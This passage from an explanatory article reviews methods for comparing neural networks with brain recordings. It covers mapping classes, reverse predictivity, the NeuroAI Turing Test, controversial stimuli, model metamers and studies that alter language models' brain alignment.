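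The main objection is that the researchers used the brain recordings themselves to raise the brain score, while engineers train most networks without them. Huang and colleagues agree that ordinary training reaches only a narrow range of the possible solutions. They trained 50 small recurrent networks separately on a memory task, and all 50 had similar representations. When they steered networks away from ten of these starting points, the resulting representations were several times as far apart.

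Ordinary training doesn't seem to find the steered solutions unaided, but they were stable once steering had produced them. When the researchers resumed ordinary training on some of the small steered networks, the networks stayed close to where steering had left them. Nobody has run the same check on the transformers with altered brain scores.

For two networks trained in the usual way, a difference in brain score is probably less due to chance than the steering results alone suggest. Comparing a network with a brain is harder, because evolution and experience may favour quite different solutions from the ones ordinary training finds.

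## How flexible the mapping should be, and in which direction

In the odd-one-out simulations, more flexible fits predicted people's choices better but were worse at identifying the model that had generated the data. Researchers who compare models with brain recordings face a similar choice when they pick a mapping class, the set of functions they allow between model and brain. If a function in the set can undo a difference between the two systems, that difference can't lower the score.

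### From paired units to neural networks

The main mapping classes run roughly from strict to flexible:

| Mapping class | What the mapping may do | What it treats as the same |
|---|---|---|
| One-to-one matching | Pair each unit with one other unit | The same units in a different order |
| Soft matching | Split a unit's match among several units | The same units, some with duplicates |
| Rotation (Procrustes) | Rotate or mirror all the activations together | The same distances between stimuli, along different axes |
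| Sparse linear | Use weighted sums of a few units | The same units, rescaled or mixed in small groups |
| Full linear | Use any weighted sums | The same information in any linear arrangement |
| Nonlinear network | Compute almost any function | The same information in almost any format |

The order is rough because rotations and sparse maps each allow something the other doesn't. A rotation can mix every unit with every other, and a sparse map can magnify one unit tenfold.

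Model A from the earlier example has a unit for "animate" and a unit for "size", and model B has units for their sum and their difference. The best one-to-one matching pairs units that correlate at only 0.71. If both models have the same overall scale, a rotation turns one exactly into the other. If we then multiply model A's size unit by 10, no rotation works, but a linear map still does. A third model could have one unit for size and one for animacy multiplied by size. No weighted sum of these two units predicts animacy at all. A nonlinear network can multiply them, which recovers animacy because size is always 1 or −1, so its square is 1.

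One-to-one matching requires equal numbers of units, and a network rarely has as many units as a recording has neurons. Khosla and Williams (2023), in *Soft Matching Distance*, get round this by letting matches split. Each of the $N_x$ units in one system has a share of $1/N_x$ to give out, and each of the $N_y$ units in the other has room for $1/N_y$. The score is the highest average correlation that any such allocation $P$ can reach:

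$$s = \max_P \sum_{i,j} P_{ij}\, r_{ij},$$

where $r_{ij}$ is the correlation between unit $i$ and unit $j$, the rows of $P$ sum to $1/N_x$, the columns sum to $1/N_y$, and no entry is negative.

The fixed shares stop a large network from matching everything. Khosla and Williams give the example of two networks with three units each and nothing in common, and a third network that contains copies of all six units. If every unit in the small networks could pick its best partner, both would match the large network perfectly, although they don't match each other at all. Soft matching gives each small network a score of 0.5 with the large network, because half of the large network's units have no partner in the small one.

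Soft matching also gives the same result whichever system comes first. CKA and the Procrustes measure do too, as *Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains* (2024) points out, but linear regression does not.

### Choosing a mapping for a purpose

Ivanova, Schrimpf and colleagues (2022), in *Beyond linear regression*, argue that the right mapping depends on the researchers' goal. If they only want to know whether a brain area carries some information, such as what scene a person is imagining, any mapping that succeeds on new data is acceptable. The same is true if they want a brain simulator accurate enough to try out experiments on.

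When the goal is instead to compare models, Ivanova and colleagues see a good reason to use linear maps. If the question is whether IT cortex resembles an early or a late layer of a network, a powerful nonlinear mapping could turn the early layer's features into the late layer's and so hide the difference between the layers. Researchers who want to interpret individual weights need a stricter linear map, with few nonzero weights and features they can name.

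They are less convinced by the argument that a linear map imitates what a downstream neuron could read out. Real neurons probably read from few inputs and combine them nonlinearly, so a linear map is too permissive about how many inputs are used and too restrictive about how they are combined. A decoder that uses signals from the whole brain has no biological counterpart, since no region receives input from everywhere.

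Ivanova and colleagues therefore want researchers to measure how complex a mapping is instead of asking only whether it is linear. One measure they suggest is the number of training examples a mapping needs to reach a given accuracy. If two sets of features predict brain activity equally well, the set that needs the simpler mapping may be the better match. By that standard, model A is a better account of the "animate" voxel than model B, because it needs one unit and model B needs two.

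Yerxa, Chung and Simoncelli (2026), in *Modeling Visual Cortex by Maximizing Layer-wise Multiscale Manifold Capacity*, applied this idea to macaque neurons. For each neuron, they used the lasso to select from 5 to 1,000 of a network's units, then refitted those units with ridge regression. The gap between trained networks and a network with random weights was generally widest when the regression could use only a few units. In V1, the random network came closer to a network trained on labelled photographs only when the regression could use hundreds of units for each neuron. A full regression can use thousands, so it can hide how widely a network scatters the information that a neuron carries.

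A linear fit can also succeed without the units that look most relevant. Some regions of human visual cortex respond most to faces, bodies or places, and some units in image networks prefer the same categories. *Category selectivity observed in the human brain is distinct from category selectivity observed in artificial neural networks* tested whether encoding models of these regions depend on those units, by fitting the regressions first without them and then with only them. The units were neither necessary nor sufficient for predicting the regions' responses. Accurate prediction of a face region is therefore poor evidence that a network has similar face-selective units.

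### Whether the axes matter

Requiring single units to match makes sense only if the units are more than an arbitrary choice of axes. Braun and colleagues analysed two-layer linear networks, where the choice is arbitrary because the next layer can undo any invertible mixing of the hidden units. Most networks, however, apply a nonlinear step to each unit separately, such as setting negative values to zero. Rotating the axes first changes the effect of that step, so training may favour some axes over others.

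Khosla and Williams tested this by gradually rotating one network's activations from the original axes to random ones and measuring the soft-matching score with a second network at each step. The score fell steadily, whereas it should not have changed if the original axes were arbitrary. It fell whether the two networks differed in random starting weights, architecture or training images, and in both early and late layers. Measures unaffected by rotation, such as RSA and CKA, would have given the same score throughout.

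These networks therefore tend to develop similar units, though being more similar than after a random rotation is a weak test. The result supports treating matches between units as meaningful, but it doesn't show that networks and brains share units.

For that comparison, Khosla and Williams used fMRI responses from four people in the Natural Scenes Dataset who had each seen the same 1,000 photographs three times. They compared four networks trained to recognise objects with three streams of higher visual cortex: the ventral stream, which supports object recognition, and the lateral and dorsal streams, which researchers have linked to social perception and action. Linear regression gave similar scores to the combinations of network and stream. Soft matching gave convolutional networks higher scores than transformers in the ventral stream, and gave the ventral stream higher scores than the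 other two, as one might expect of networks trained on objects. But each voxel pools many neurons, so a match between a unit and a voxel doesn't show that the unit matches a single neuron.

Stricter mappings also sort networks into families better. *Measuring the Measures* (2025) scored each method by d′, the gap between similarities within families and similarities across families, in units of their spread. Soft matching scored 3.59, rotation 3.03 and linear predictivity 2.02. *Comparing and Integrating Different Notions of Representational Correspondence in Neural Systems* (2025) found the same order and suggested that the information a linear map can reach may be more alike across families than their geometry is. If so, the ties on brain benchmarks are partly real, because very different networks make similar information linearly available but arrange it differently.

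### Using other animals as the standard

A strict mapping can also fail to match systems that should count as similar. No two brains have matching sets of neurons, and by one estimate the number of neurons in the human neocortex varies between people by up to a factor of two. If one-to-one matching fails between the brains of two healthy monkeys, a model's failure on the same test is weak evidence against the model.

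Thobani and colleagues propose comparing a model with a brain using only the functions needed to compare one animal with another. These functions form their inter-animal transform class, the strictest set that maps one animal's responses to another's as accurately as possible. It would be unfair to require one-to-one matching from a model if predicting one mouse's responses from another's takes a linear map. A linear map would in turn be too lenient if a rotation were enough between mice. Because prediction works in both directions between mice, it should also work in both directions between model and brain.

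Nobody can search all possible sets of functions, so Thobani and colleagues compared a few familiar ones. They began with the simulated animals described earlier, which were copies of one version of AlexNet, an image network. They fitted each mapping on 8,000 photographs and tested it on 2,000.

A small example shows why linear maps between these copies worked less well after each layer's nonlinear step than before it. The networks used the softplus function, $f(z) = \log(1 + e^z)$, a smoothed version of setting negative values to zero. Suppose two units in one copy receive inputs $a$ and $b$, and a unit in another copy receives $a + b$. With $a$ fixed at 3, these are the outputs:

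| Input $b$ | Output of the first copy's $b$ unit | Output of the second copy's unit |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.13 | 1.31 |
| 0 | 0.69 | 3.05 |
| 2 | 2.13 | 5.01 |

Between the first two rows, the second copy's output rises about three times as much as the first copy's. Between the last two rows, it rises only 1.4 times as much. No single weight on the $b$ unit fits both, even though the inputs are exactly linearly related.

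The remedy is to undo the nonlinear step, fit the linear map, and apply the step again:

$$\hat{y} = f\big(W f^{-1}(x)\big).$$

In the example, inverting softplus recovers $a$ and $b$, adding them gives 1, 3 and 5, and applying softplus gives the right outputs. Thobani and colleagues call this the Zippering Transform because the copies diverge at each nonlinear step and come back together before the next, like the teeth of a zip. A seven-layer network trained on a million activation patterns did not predict the copies substantially better than this transform, so more flexibility would probably have helped little.

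The activation function of real neurons isn't known, so Thobani and colleagues also built an approximate version. It rescales the first animal's responses to look normally distributed and uses an exponential function for the last step. In the simulation, its results fell between those of linear regression and the exact version.

### Too strict and too flexible

A mapping that predicts everything from everything would also align the copies. To rule this out, Thobani and colleagues measured specificity, which is high when a mapping finds the same area similar across animals and different areas dissimilar. For each set of responses, let $a$ be its average dissimilarity to the same area in other animals and $b$ its average dissimilarity to other areas. The silhouette score is

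$$s = \frac{b-a}{\max(a,b)}.$$

Made-up numbers show how a mapping can fail at either extreme:

| Mapping | Same area, $a$ | Other areas, $b$ | Silhouette |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very strict | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.11 |
| In between | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.67 |
| Very flexible | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.50 |

The strict mapping finds everything dissimilar, including the same area in two animals. The flexible one finds everything similar.

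In the simulated population, with layers in place of brain areas, the exact Zippering Transform had the highest specificity. Soft matching did worse than linear regression because it found little match between the same layer in two copies. The seven-layer network was less specific than the Zippering Transform because it made the layers harder to tell apart. It still scored slightly above linear regression, so in this test being too flexible reduced specificity less than being too strict.

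The mouse data were electrode recordings from six brain areas in 31 animals viewing 118 stimuli. Soft matching again predicted other animals' responses worst, linear regression did better, and the approximate Zippering Transform did better still. Both more flexible methods were also more specific than soft matching. The human data were fMRI responses to 1,000 photographs in seven visual areas. Ridge regression gave the best predictions and the highest specificity, and correcting for the activation function didn't help, perhaps because a voxel averages over too many neurons. Sparse regression was worse than ridge on both measures. Averaging may explain this too, since a voxel that pools many neurons should need many predictors.

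The evidence that very flexible mappings lose specificity comes from the simulation. A thousand photographs are too few to train a large nonlinear network as a mapping, so Thobani and colleagues couldn't test one on the human data. The shortage also affects which class of mapping looks best, because a flexible mapping needs more stimuli to fit well. With ten times as many photographs, a more flexible class might outperform ridge regression.

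These results are compatible with the finding that strict mappings are best at sorting networks into families, because sorting networks depends on detecting differences between them, while recognising V1 in two people depends on disregarding differences between the people. Claims about what networks share with human brains in general require the second ability, since we can't use a method that fails to match one person with another to show that a network doesn't match people.

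The simulated animals differed only in random seed and training order, whereas real animals also differ in genes, anatomy and experience. Thobani and colleagues acknowledge that mappings between simulated animals may not resemble mappings between brains. They also expect the true class of mappings to be more restricted than the class of all linear maps. If brains have preferred axes, as Khosla and Williams's networks do, the best mapping may combine the correction for the activation function with limits on which units can mix.

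### Predicting the model from the brain

Mapping in both directions affected model comparisons more than the choice between a strict and a flexible mapping did. Thobani and colleagues compared ordinary image networks with topographic ones, whose training pushed units with similar responses close together, as in the cortex. Linear maps from the networks to human fMRI data hardly separated the two kinds, but maps from the fMRI data to the networks clearly favoured topographic networks trained with a moderate push towards this layout. When the team repeated Khosla and Williams's comparison of convolutional networks and transformers, linear regression in both directions separated the models more than soft matching did.

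Model A and the "animate" voxel show what the second direction adds.

| What we predict | From what | Best weights | $R^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voxel | Both units | 1 on "animate", 0 on "size" | 1 |
| "Animate" unit | Voxel | 1 | 1 |
| "Size" unit | Voxel | 0 | 0 |

The forward $R^2$ is 1 and the mean reverse $R^2$ is 0.5. The voxel gets a weight of 0 for the "size" unit because the animals and the objects each include one large thing and one small one.

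In *Reverse Predictivity*, Muzellec and Kar (2025) tested how well artificial networks predict neurons in macaque IT cortex, and how well those neurons predict the networks' units. According to York University's *Rethinking brain-like artificial intelligence* (2026), they used 1,320 images of ten kinds of object and another 300 in altered styles, such as outlines and drawings. Networks that explained about half the variance in the neurons' responses often contained units that the neurons could not predict. When Muzellec and Kar used one monkey's neurons to predict another's, prediction worked equally well in both directions.

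They call the units that IT predicts well "common" and the rest "unique". In an earlier conference abstract, *Beyond One-Way Mapping* (2025), they reported that the best-predicted units were better at predicting how well people and macaques tell objects apart. This closer tie to behavior gives the distinction some significance beyond the regression.

However, which units count as common depends on the axes. In model B, the voxel predicts the "sum" unit and the "difference" unit with an $R^2$ of 0.5 each. Model B contains exactly the same information as model A and has the same mean reverse score, but it has no unique unit. The mean reverse score measures how much of a network's variance the brain can account for, but dividing the network into brain-like units and other units makes sense only if its axes are meaningful.

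### Whether small recordings explain the asymmetry

Experimenters can read every unit in a network but only a small sample of the neurons in IT. Suppose a network were a perfect copy of a monkey's IT cortex, with 100 independent and equally strong dimensions, and the electrodes picked up 30 of them. The network would predict every recorded neuron perfectly, but the recorded neurons would account for only 30% of the network's variance. The copy would therefore show a large asymmetry between the two directions of prediction and appear to have many unique units.

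Symmetry between monkeys doesn't by itself confirm that the mismatch with networks is real, though Muzellec and Kar take it as confirmation. If the electrodes picked up a random 30 of 100 dimensions in each of two identical monkeys, each sample would predict about 30% of the other, so the scores would be symmetric even though the sampling was poor. The height of the scores is more informative. If a sample of neurons predicts another monkey's IT neurons very well but predicts many of the network's units poorly, those units contain something that IT neurons of the kind recorded do not. One could check this directly by randomly choosing as many network units as there are recorded neurons and seeing whether the asymmetry remains. Thobani and colleagues list the sampling of neurons as an open problem for mapping from brain to model.

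In *Bidirectional Representational Alignment Between Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, Kostousov, Kaushik and Laschowski (2026) kept the recordings fixed and changed the network. They used 168 recording sites in IT and 3,200 images, and trained versions of SimCLR, a network that learns from unlabelled photographs. In some versions, they added a penalty that controlled how quickly the variance in one layer fell from its strongest dimension to its weaker ones. When it fell more steeply, the recordings explained 29% of the layer's variance, up from 12%, but forward predictivity decreased.

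The same recording sites gave very different reverse scores, so the number of sites can't be the only cause of the asymmetry. But it could still be part of the cause. The steeper fall-off lowered the layer's effective dimensionality, and any limited recording will account for more of a layer that has fewer dimensions. In the example of the perfect copy, cutting the network to the 30 recorded dimensions would raise the reverse score to 100% but make the network a worse copy of the brain.

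A unit that the recordings can't predict might also correspond to information in another brain area, or to information that IT holds in a nonlinear format. In York University's account, Kar says that networks solve visual tasks partly with strategies the brain may not use. The asymmetry is a reason to suspect this, but a reverse regression from one area can't establish what the whole brain lacks. It can correct the common overstatement that a forward score of 50% means half of the network is like the brain.

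### Equal scores from different dimensions

Even in the forward direction, two predictions with the same accuracy can capture different parts of the brain's response. In *Beyond Prediction Accuracy*, Nakamura, Nakai and colleagues (2026) examined which parts predictions capture. They used recordings of V1 to V4 from the eight people in the Natural Scenes Dataset, for the 515 photographs that all eight had seen at least three times.

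They first split each person's repeated responses in half and used one half to predict the other. The patterns across voxels that this recovered again and again became the reference dimensions, each with a weight $\omega_j$ for how reliably it reappeared. Three dimensions carried 88.6% of the weight on average. They then predicted the same voxels from a network, or from another person's brain, and asked how much of each reference dimension $u_j$ lay within the patterns that the prediction could produce. With those patterns as the columns of $Q$, the coverage of the first $k$ dimensions is

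$$C_k = \frac{\sum_{j=1}^{k} \omega_j \lVert Q^\top u_j \rVert^2}{\sum_{j=1}^{k} \omega_j}.$$

If three dimensions have weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, a prediction that includes only the first has a coverage of 0.6, and one that includes the first two has a coverage of 0.9. The first prediction might still be as accurate overall if it is more accurate on its one dimension.

Other people's brains covered 96% of the first dimension and 87% of the first ten. Nakamura and colleagues then looked for pairs of networks with the same design, one trained and one with random weights, that predicted a brain area almost equally well. They found 29 pairs, which differed in accuracy by an average of only 0.0024. The trained networks' coverage was 0.149 higher, averaged over the first ten values of $k$. Two human brains that predicted a third equally well rarely differed in coverage by more than 0.035, but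 23 of the 29 network pairs differed by more than that. The trained network had the higher coverage in 21 of those 23 pairs.

Judged by accuracy alone, training on a million photographs would have appeared to make no difference in these cases. The coverage measure shows whether a prediction can vary along a dimension, but not how accurately it does so. Nakamura and colleagues also don't say what the dimensions represent, because similar solutions can rotate them. V1 to V4 are not the first areas where one would look for a concept such as "animate", so the method would have to work in higher areas before it could show that a network lacks a particular human distinction.

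### The NeuroAI Turing Test

Feather, Khosla and colleagues (2025), in *Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test*, turn the comparison with other brains into a pass mark. Alan Turing's original test asks whether a machine's behavior is indistinguishable from a person's. Theirs also requires the model's internal activity to be no further from a brain than one brain is from another. Researchers choose a measure $M$ and collect two sets of distances,

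$$\Delta_{\text{organism}} = \{M(X_i, X_j) : i \neq j\}, \qquad \Delta_{\text{model}} = \{M(X_m, X_i)\},$$

where $X_i$ and $X_j$ are recordings from two individuals and $X_m$ holds the model's activations. The model passes if a statistical test finds no significant difference between the two sets and the model's distances aren't systematically larger.

Researchers usually report how far a model falls short of the noise ceiling, which they estimate from one animal's responses to repeated stimuli. Feather and colleagues argue that other animals fall short of that ceiling too, and that the gap between two animals shouldn't count against a model. By their standard, models are closer to the goal than they seemed in some areas, reaching about 90% of the similarity between animals in standard datasets from macaque IT and mouse visual cortex. Models still fall far short in the macaque's dorsomedial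 frontal cortex and in human hearing and language. By the same reasoning, Feather and colleagues argue that the drop in scores in Malhotra and Bowers's background-swap experiment means little unless we know how another monkey's brain would have done.

The test is too easy when the data include few neurons or stimuli, because two animals then look less similar than they are, and a model can reach that level of similarity without being much like either. Feather and colleagues accept this but regard it as a fault of the datasets, one that researchers can detect by checking whether the similarity between animals keeps rising as they add data.

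The statistical part of the test also has little power when there are few animals, and many macaque studies use two or three. With three animals, a symmetric measure gives three distances between animals and three between the model and the animals. Even if the model's three distances are all larger than the other three, a two-sided rank-sum test gives a p-value of 0.10, which is not significant at the usual level. The conclusion then depends on how researchers define "systematically larger". Failing to detect a difference is weak evidence that none exists, especially with so few animals.

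A model can also be closer to each person than people are to one another, if it resembles an average brain and individuals differ from the average in their own ways. Feather and colleagues compare this to the wisdom of crowds. Such a model would easily pass the test, though it wouldn't look like any actual person's brain. They mention a stricter version of the test in which separate copies of a model must also vary as much as people do.

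The choice of $M$ matters as much as the pass mark. A network that contains everything in a monkey's IT cortex and much more would pass with one-way linear regression but could fail with regression in both directions. Feather and colleagues recommend using many measures and the strictest suitable mapping, which they think also guards against researchers optimising for one score. This means "passed the NeuroAI Turing Test" has no fixed meaning until someone names the measure, the brain area and the stimuli.

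Individual variation is also a questionable standard for judging a model where people differ a lot. If people's responses in some area predict one another at a correlation of only 0.3, a model needs only 0.3 to pass. Other people's responses might reach 0.3 by predicting the part of the response that everyone shares, while the model reaches it by predicting something else. A single score can't show which part the model has captured.

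## Tests that can separate models with equal fits

When two models have equal scores, testing them on more stimuli of the same kind may not separate them. In photographs, for example, animals shaped like elephants also have elephant skin, so a model that represents only shape and one that represents only texture will make nearly the same predictions. Holding out some of the photographs for testing doesn't help, because shape and texture go together in those too.

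Suppose a voxel responds only to animal shapes. One model has a unit for animal shape, the other has a unit for animal texture, and the two units agree on 97.5% of photographs. With a noise ceiling of 0.5, the shape model scores 0.50 and the texture model 0.475. Chance could easily produce a gap that small on 200 test photographs. If every test picture instead combines an animal's shape with an object's texture, or the reverse, the shape model still scores 0.50 but the texture model scores −0.50. Twenty such pictures separate the models about as well as 1,000 ordinary photographs.

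The model that does better on ordinary photographs may be the less humanlike one. In *Controversial stimuli*, Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte (2019) imagine a network that tells pets from wild animals by traces the camera leaves in the image. This can work because owners tend to photograph pets with phones, while professionals use better equipment for wildlife. The network might agree with people's labels more often than one that ignores these traces, although people don't use them.

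### Images on which models disagree

Golan and colleagues' remedy is to build controversial stimuli, images that two models classify differently and with confidence. To find an image that model A classifies as a 7 and model B as a 3, they maximise

$$c = \min\{\,p_A(7),\; 1-p_A(3),\; p_B(3),\; 1-p_B(7)\,\},$$

where $p_A(7)$ is the probability model A gives to the image containing a 7. If A gives 0.9 to a 7 and 0.1 to a 3, while B gives 0.2 and 0.8, the score is 0.8. If the models agree, at least one of the four terms is small. The procedure starts from random noise and adjusts the pixels step by step to raise $c$. Nobody has to know the right answer in advance. People can't agree with both models, so their answers must count against at least one of them.

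In the first experiment, 30 people rated how likely it was that each digit appeared in 720 controversial images and 100 ordinary handwritten digits. The researchers compared these ratings with the outputs of nine models. Some of the models were purely discriminative, meaning they had learned only to tell the digits apart. Controversial images made from a pair of these models usually looked meaningless to people, though both models confidently classified them as digits. A generative model, which learns what images of each digit look like and picks the digit that best accounts for a new image, predicted people's ratings best. The second experiment used small photographs of ten kinds of object, and the best of its seven models had learned both to classify images and to model how they are distributed.

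No model reached the noise ceiling in either experiment, and the rankings changed when Golan and colleagues looked only at ordinary images. The winning digit model did worse than the discriminative models on ordinary digits, and a standard network pretrained on ImageNet did best on ordinary photographs. The true model should win on ordinary images too, so none of these models can be the true one. In the Zuckerman Institute's *Why are Scientists Looking to Provoke Disagreement Among AI Models*, Kriegeskorte says his group usually finds that all current models are wrong, though some are clearly less wrong than others.

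Controversial stimuli can also look natural. This is useful because people rarely see images that began as noise, so a model's failure on those might not matter much. Guo, Schütt and colleagues (2026), in *Perceived face similarity reflects inverse-generative and naturalistic discriminative objectives*, used computer-generated faces to compare six networks with the same architecture but different training. The 864 participants arranged pairs of faces by how different the two looked. The researchers used these judgments only to choose each network's best layer, not to fit weights.

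No two networks differed significantly on randomly chosen frontal faces, but two did clearly worse than the other four on controversial pairs of frontal faces. Both had learned from synthetic faces, one to identify them and the other to compress and reconstruct them. Networks that learned the same two tasks from real photographs did better, even though the test faces were synthetic.

However, the best network depended on the type of face. When the synthetic faces also varied in pose, the best networks were one trained to infer a face's underlying shape, texture and lighting, and one trained to reconstruct real photographs. On random photorealistic faces, a network trained to identify people in real photographs did better than all the others, although it had been among the weakest on random faces that varied in pose. Controversial stimuli can separate models that fit equally well, but the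 result may hold only for the kind of image tested.

### Images that a model cannot tell apart

Metamers are physically different stimuli that produce the same response in a system. For example, two different mixtures of light can look like the same yellow. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, made metamers for networks. They ran a photograph through a network and saved the activations at one stage. Then they adjusted the pixels of a noise image until it produced almost the same activations. Each stage of these networks depends only on earlier ones, so the later stages matched too, and the network gave both images the same label.

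People saw the metamers and chose among 16 categories. They could recognise those from early stages, which still closely resembled the original photographs. Those from the last stages mostly looked like noise, and people's accuracy on them was close to the 6% expected from guessing. The first five networks tested included the top two on Brain-Score at the time. Results were similar for networks trained without labels, networks trained to rely less on texture, and networks that recognise spoken words.

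Encoding models have the same weakness that metamers reveal in the networks they are built on. An encoding model predicts a brain response as a weighted sum of activations, so if an elephant photograph and a patch of noise produce the same activations, it predicts the same response to both, whatever its weights. Someone who sees an elephant in one and nothing in the other presumably has different responses in IT. The encoding model would then be wrong about at least one of the images, but testing it on ordinary photographs would never reveal the error. Feather and colleagues tested only recognition, so this prediction about brain responses still has to be tested with recordings.

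Across 26 vision networks, those with higher Brain-Scores for V4 and IT tended to have slightly more recognisable metamers, but neither correlation was significant after correction for multiple tests. The measures were reliable enough to show a correlation of up to 0.92 for IT. Across 17 auditory networks, the correlation between metamer recognisability and brain scores was −0.06 for the whole auditory cortex and 0.58 for a region that responds to speech, which was also not significant. With so few networks, a moderate relation could exist, but brain scores clearly don't capture most of the differences that metamers reveal.

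Adversarial training made the metamers easier for people to recognise, though never as easy as natural images, and easier for other networks to classify. In general, people recognised a network's metamers about as well as other networks did. Much of the mismatch with people therefore comes from quirks of individual networks. What many networks have in common may be closer to human vision, which fits Chen and Bonner's finding that the dimensions shared across networks match the brain best.

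Feather and colleagues stress that passing the test proves little. A system that copies its input would pass, because the only metamer of an image would be the image itself. Failing shows that the network's features can't fully explain how people recognise things, but the brain may still have those features. Individual people might also have metamers that nobody else would recognise, and researchers can't currently check this. But changes to training and architecture made the networks' quirks much smaller, so recognition doesn't require quirks this large.

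### The demand for controlled experiments

Metamers and controversial stimuli can show that a model is wrong without identifying the property it gets wrong. *Deep problems with neural network models of human vision* (Bowers, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) recommends testing hypotheses about particular properties by changing one and keeping the rest fixed. For instance, an experimenter can compare photographs with line drawings of the same objects to find out whether people recognise objects by shape. Malhotra and Bowers applied the same logic to a brain benchmark in their background swap.

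Bowers and colleagues object that benchmarks discard this kind of information even when their data include it. One of Brain-Score's behavioral datasets comes from experiments that compared photographs with line drawings, but the benchmark averages across conditions. Suppose one model's agreement with people is 0.8 on photographs and 0.2 on drawings, while another's is 0.5 on both. Their averages are the same, though only the first model depends heavily on something that drawings lack. Comparing models doesn't solve the problem if they differ in architecture, training and data at once.

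The critics also claim that networks account for almost no findings from psychology. *Severe testing of deep learning models of cognition (ii)* (2026) describes an experiment relevant to concepts, in which people and a network learned to classify figures made of parts. At first the network seemed to do as well as people. When the experimenters reversed the relation between the parts, so that what had been above was now below, people changed their answers but the network didn't. This suggests that the network had learned the parts without the relation. The same page reports the critics' charge that peer review rewards studies that emphasise similarities between networks and people.

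Defenders replied that this criticism treats networks as a single theory. In *Deep neural networks are not a single hypothesis*, Golan, Taylor and colleagues (2023) call networks a language for expressing computational hypotheses. On that view, the failure with parts and relations counts against one trained network, and the proper response is to build another that might succeed. Op de Beeck and Bracci (2023) similarly see networks as a general modelling framework for psychology that lets researchers study both the overall structure of human representations and individual phenomena. Networks also work directly on photographs. Bowers and colleagues concede that psychological models typically can't identify objects in natural images, an ability many defenders consider a minimum requirement for a model of vision.

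These are good reasons to keep building networks, but they don't strengthen the inference from a high score to a shared concept. If networks are a language for expressing hypotheses, a high score supports only the hypothesis that particular network expresses, and only against rivals that would have scored lower. In practice, the two sides' aims overlap. Golan and Kriegeskorte signed the reply and also invented controversial stimuli, and the face study avoided one of the critics' complaints by keeping the architecture fixed. The face study still doesn't identify which properties of a face people were comparing, though a controlled experiment could.

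### Training a language model to predict the brain badly

Researchers can also change a model's brain score, rather than the stimuli, and look for effects on its other abilities. Merlin and Toneva (2026) did this in *When Language Models Lose Their Mind* with small versions of BERT, GPT-2 and Llama, using fMRI recordings of people reading a Harry Potter chapter or stories from a radio show. They gave each model an extra output that learned to predict the scans, and trained the rest of the model to make that prediction harder. At the same time, the model continued its ordinary language training on the same text.

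This kind of training could harm a model regardless of what it removes, so Merlin and Toneva gave a control model the same training with the scans in scrambled order, so that they no longer matched the text. They compared the two models only for participants for whom the altered model predicted the brain significantly worse and both models were about equally good at language modelling. Six of the eight participants met both conditions for BERT and the Harry Potter data.

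They then trained simple classifiers on each model's activations for more than 200 language tasks, covering syntax, word meaning, word structure, reasoning and discourse. The control models won significantly more often overall. The evidence was weaker for GPT-2. The difference just missed significance on Harry Potter ($p = 0.055$), and the results on the radio stories were inconsistent, because the training had done less to reduce brain alignment. When the researchers averaged over models and datasets, no area of language showed a significant difference, though several did for individual combinations of model and dataset. These results measure only how often one model beat the other, not by how much.

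Merlin and Toneva conclude that brain alignment is crucial for linguistic competence. Their experiment shows that whatever the training removed was useful for the tasks, which is better evidence than a correlation across models. But the training removes anything in the activations that helps to predict the brain, which could include word length, sentence position and word frequency as well as meaning. A model could need such information for grammar tasks without having any human concept. The scrambled scans control for the training procedure, but not for the loss of this information. A useful control would remove an equal amount of linguistic information that doesn't help to predict the brain, and test whether task performance falls as much.

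The tasks also measure how well a classifier can read information from the activations, which is closer to testing whether the information is linearly readable than whether the model and the brain use it in the same way. The altered models still predicted words about as well as before, so predicting words that well didn't require a high brain score in the layer tested.

The researchers also trained models to predict brain activity better. These brain-tuned models beat the control models in every setting, but the controls were trained adversarially on scrambled scans, which may have made them worse. Compared with the original models, the brain-tuned ones did better in most settings and worse in some.

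### Choosing sentences to control the brain

Researchers can also test an encoding model by using it to select stimuli. Tuckute, Sathe and colleagues (2024), in *Driving and suppressing the human language network using large language models*, recorded fMRI from five people reading 1,000 six-word sentences. They averaged the response across the left hemisphere's language network and across people to get one number per sentence. A ridge regression on GPT2-xl's activations predicted that number for held-out sentences with a correlation of 0.38, against a noise ceiling of 0.56.

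They used the regression to search about 1.8 million other sentences for the 250 with the highest predicted responses ("drive" sentences) and the 250 with the lowest ("suppress" sentences). Three new people then read these mixed in with the original 1,000. Responses to the drive sentences were 85.7% higher than to the original sentences, and responses to the suppress sentences were 97.5% lower. When four more people read the sentences grouped by type, the differences were smaller, at 12.9% higher and 56.6% lower.

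This is a hard test of generalisation, because the people and sentences were new and many predictions lay far outside the range of the training data. The model partly failed when the team used it to rewrite sentences instead of searching for existing ones. The results often resembled lists of words, which could raise responses in the network but not lower them.

For a claim about concepts, the properties that the chosen sentences share matter more. "Turin loves me not, nor will" was a drive sentence, and "We were sitting on the couch" was a suppress sentence. Across 2,000 sentences, responses were higher when GPT2-xl gave the sentence a lower probability ($r = -0.28$) and when people rated it less grammatical (−0.31), less plausible (−0.30) or harder to picture (−0.37). A much simpler model based on these properties might have chosen sentences that worked nearly as well, but Tuckute and colleagues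 did not test this. The target was also the overall strength of the response. Two sentences with different meanings can produce equally strong responses, so a model can control that strength without sharing the concepts in the sentences.

### Naming the features that carry the fit

Two studies from 2026 examine which features in the regression drive its predictions. In *Interpreting Brain Responses to Language with Sparse Features from Language Models*, Lepori, Kay and Tuckute (2026) used a sparse autoencoder, a network that re-describes a model's activations using many more features, only a few of which are active at a time. Researchers can often name such a feature by reading the texts that activate it most. The autoencoder turned 2,304 activations from the language model Gemma 2 into about 32,000 features. Lepori and colleagues also added surprisal, a measure of how unexpected the words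 are.

Eight people had each heard 200 sentences three times in a high-resolution scanner. For each voxel, the lasso selected a few features and ridge regression fitted their weights. With about 18 features per voxel, the predictions were nearly as good as those from the full activations. In voxels that respond more to hard-to-process sentences, surprisal alone predicted responses as well as any of the larger sets. Of the 160 voxels that earlier work had linked to abstract meanings, the lasso selected a feature labelled "scenery" in 156, always with a negative weight. A feature labelled "emotions" had a positive weight in 144.

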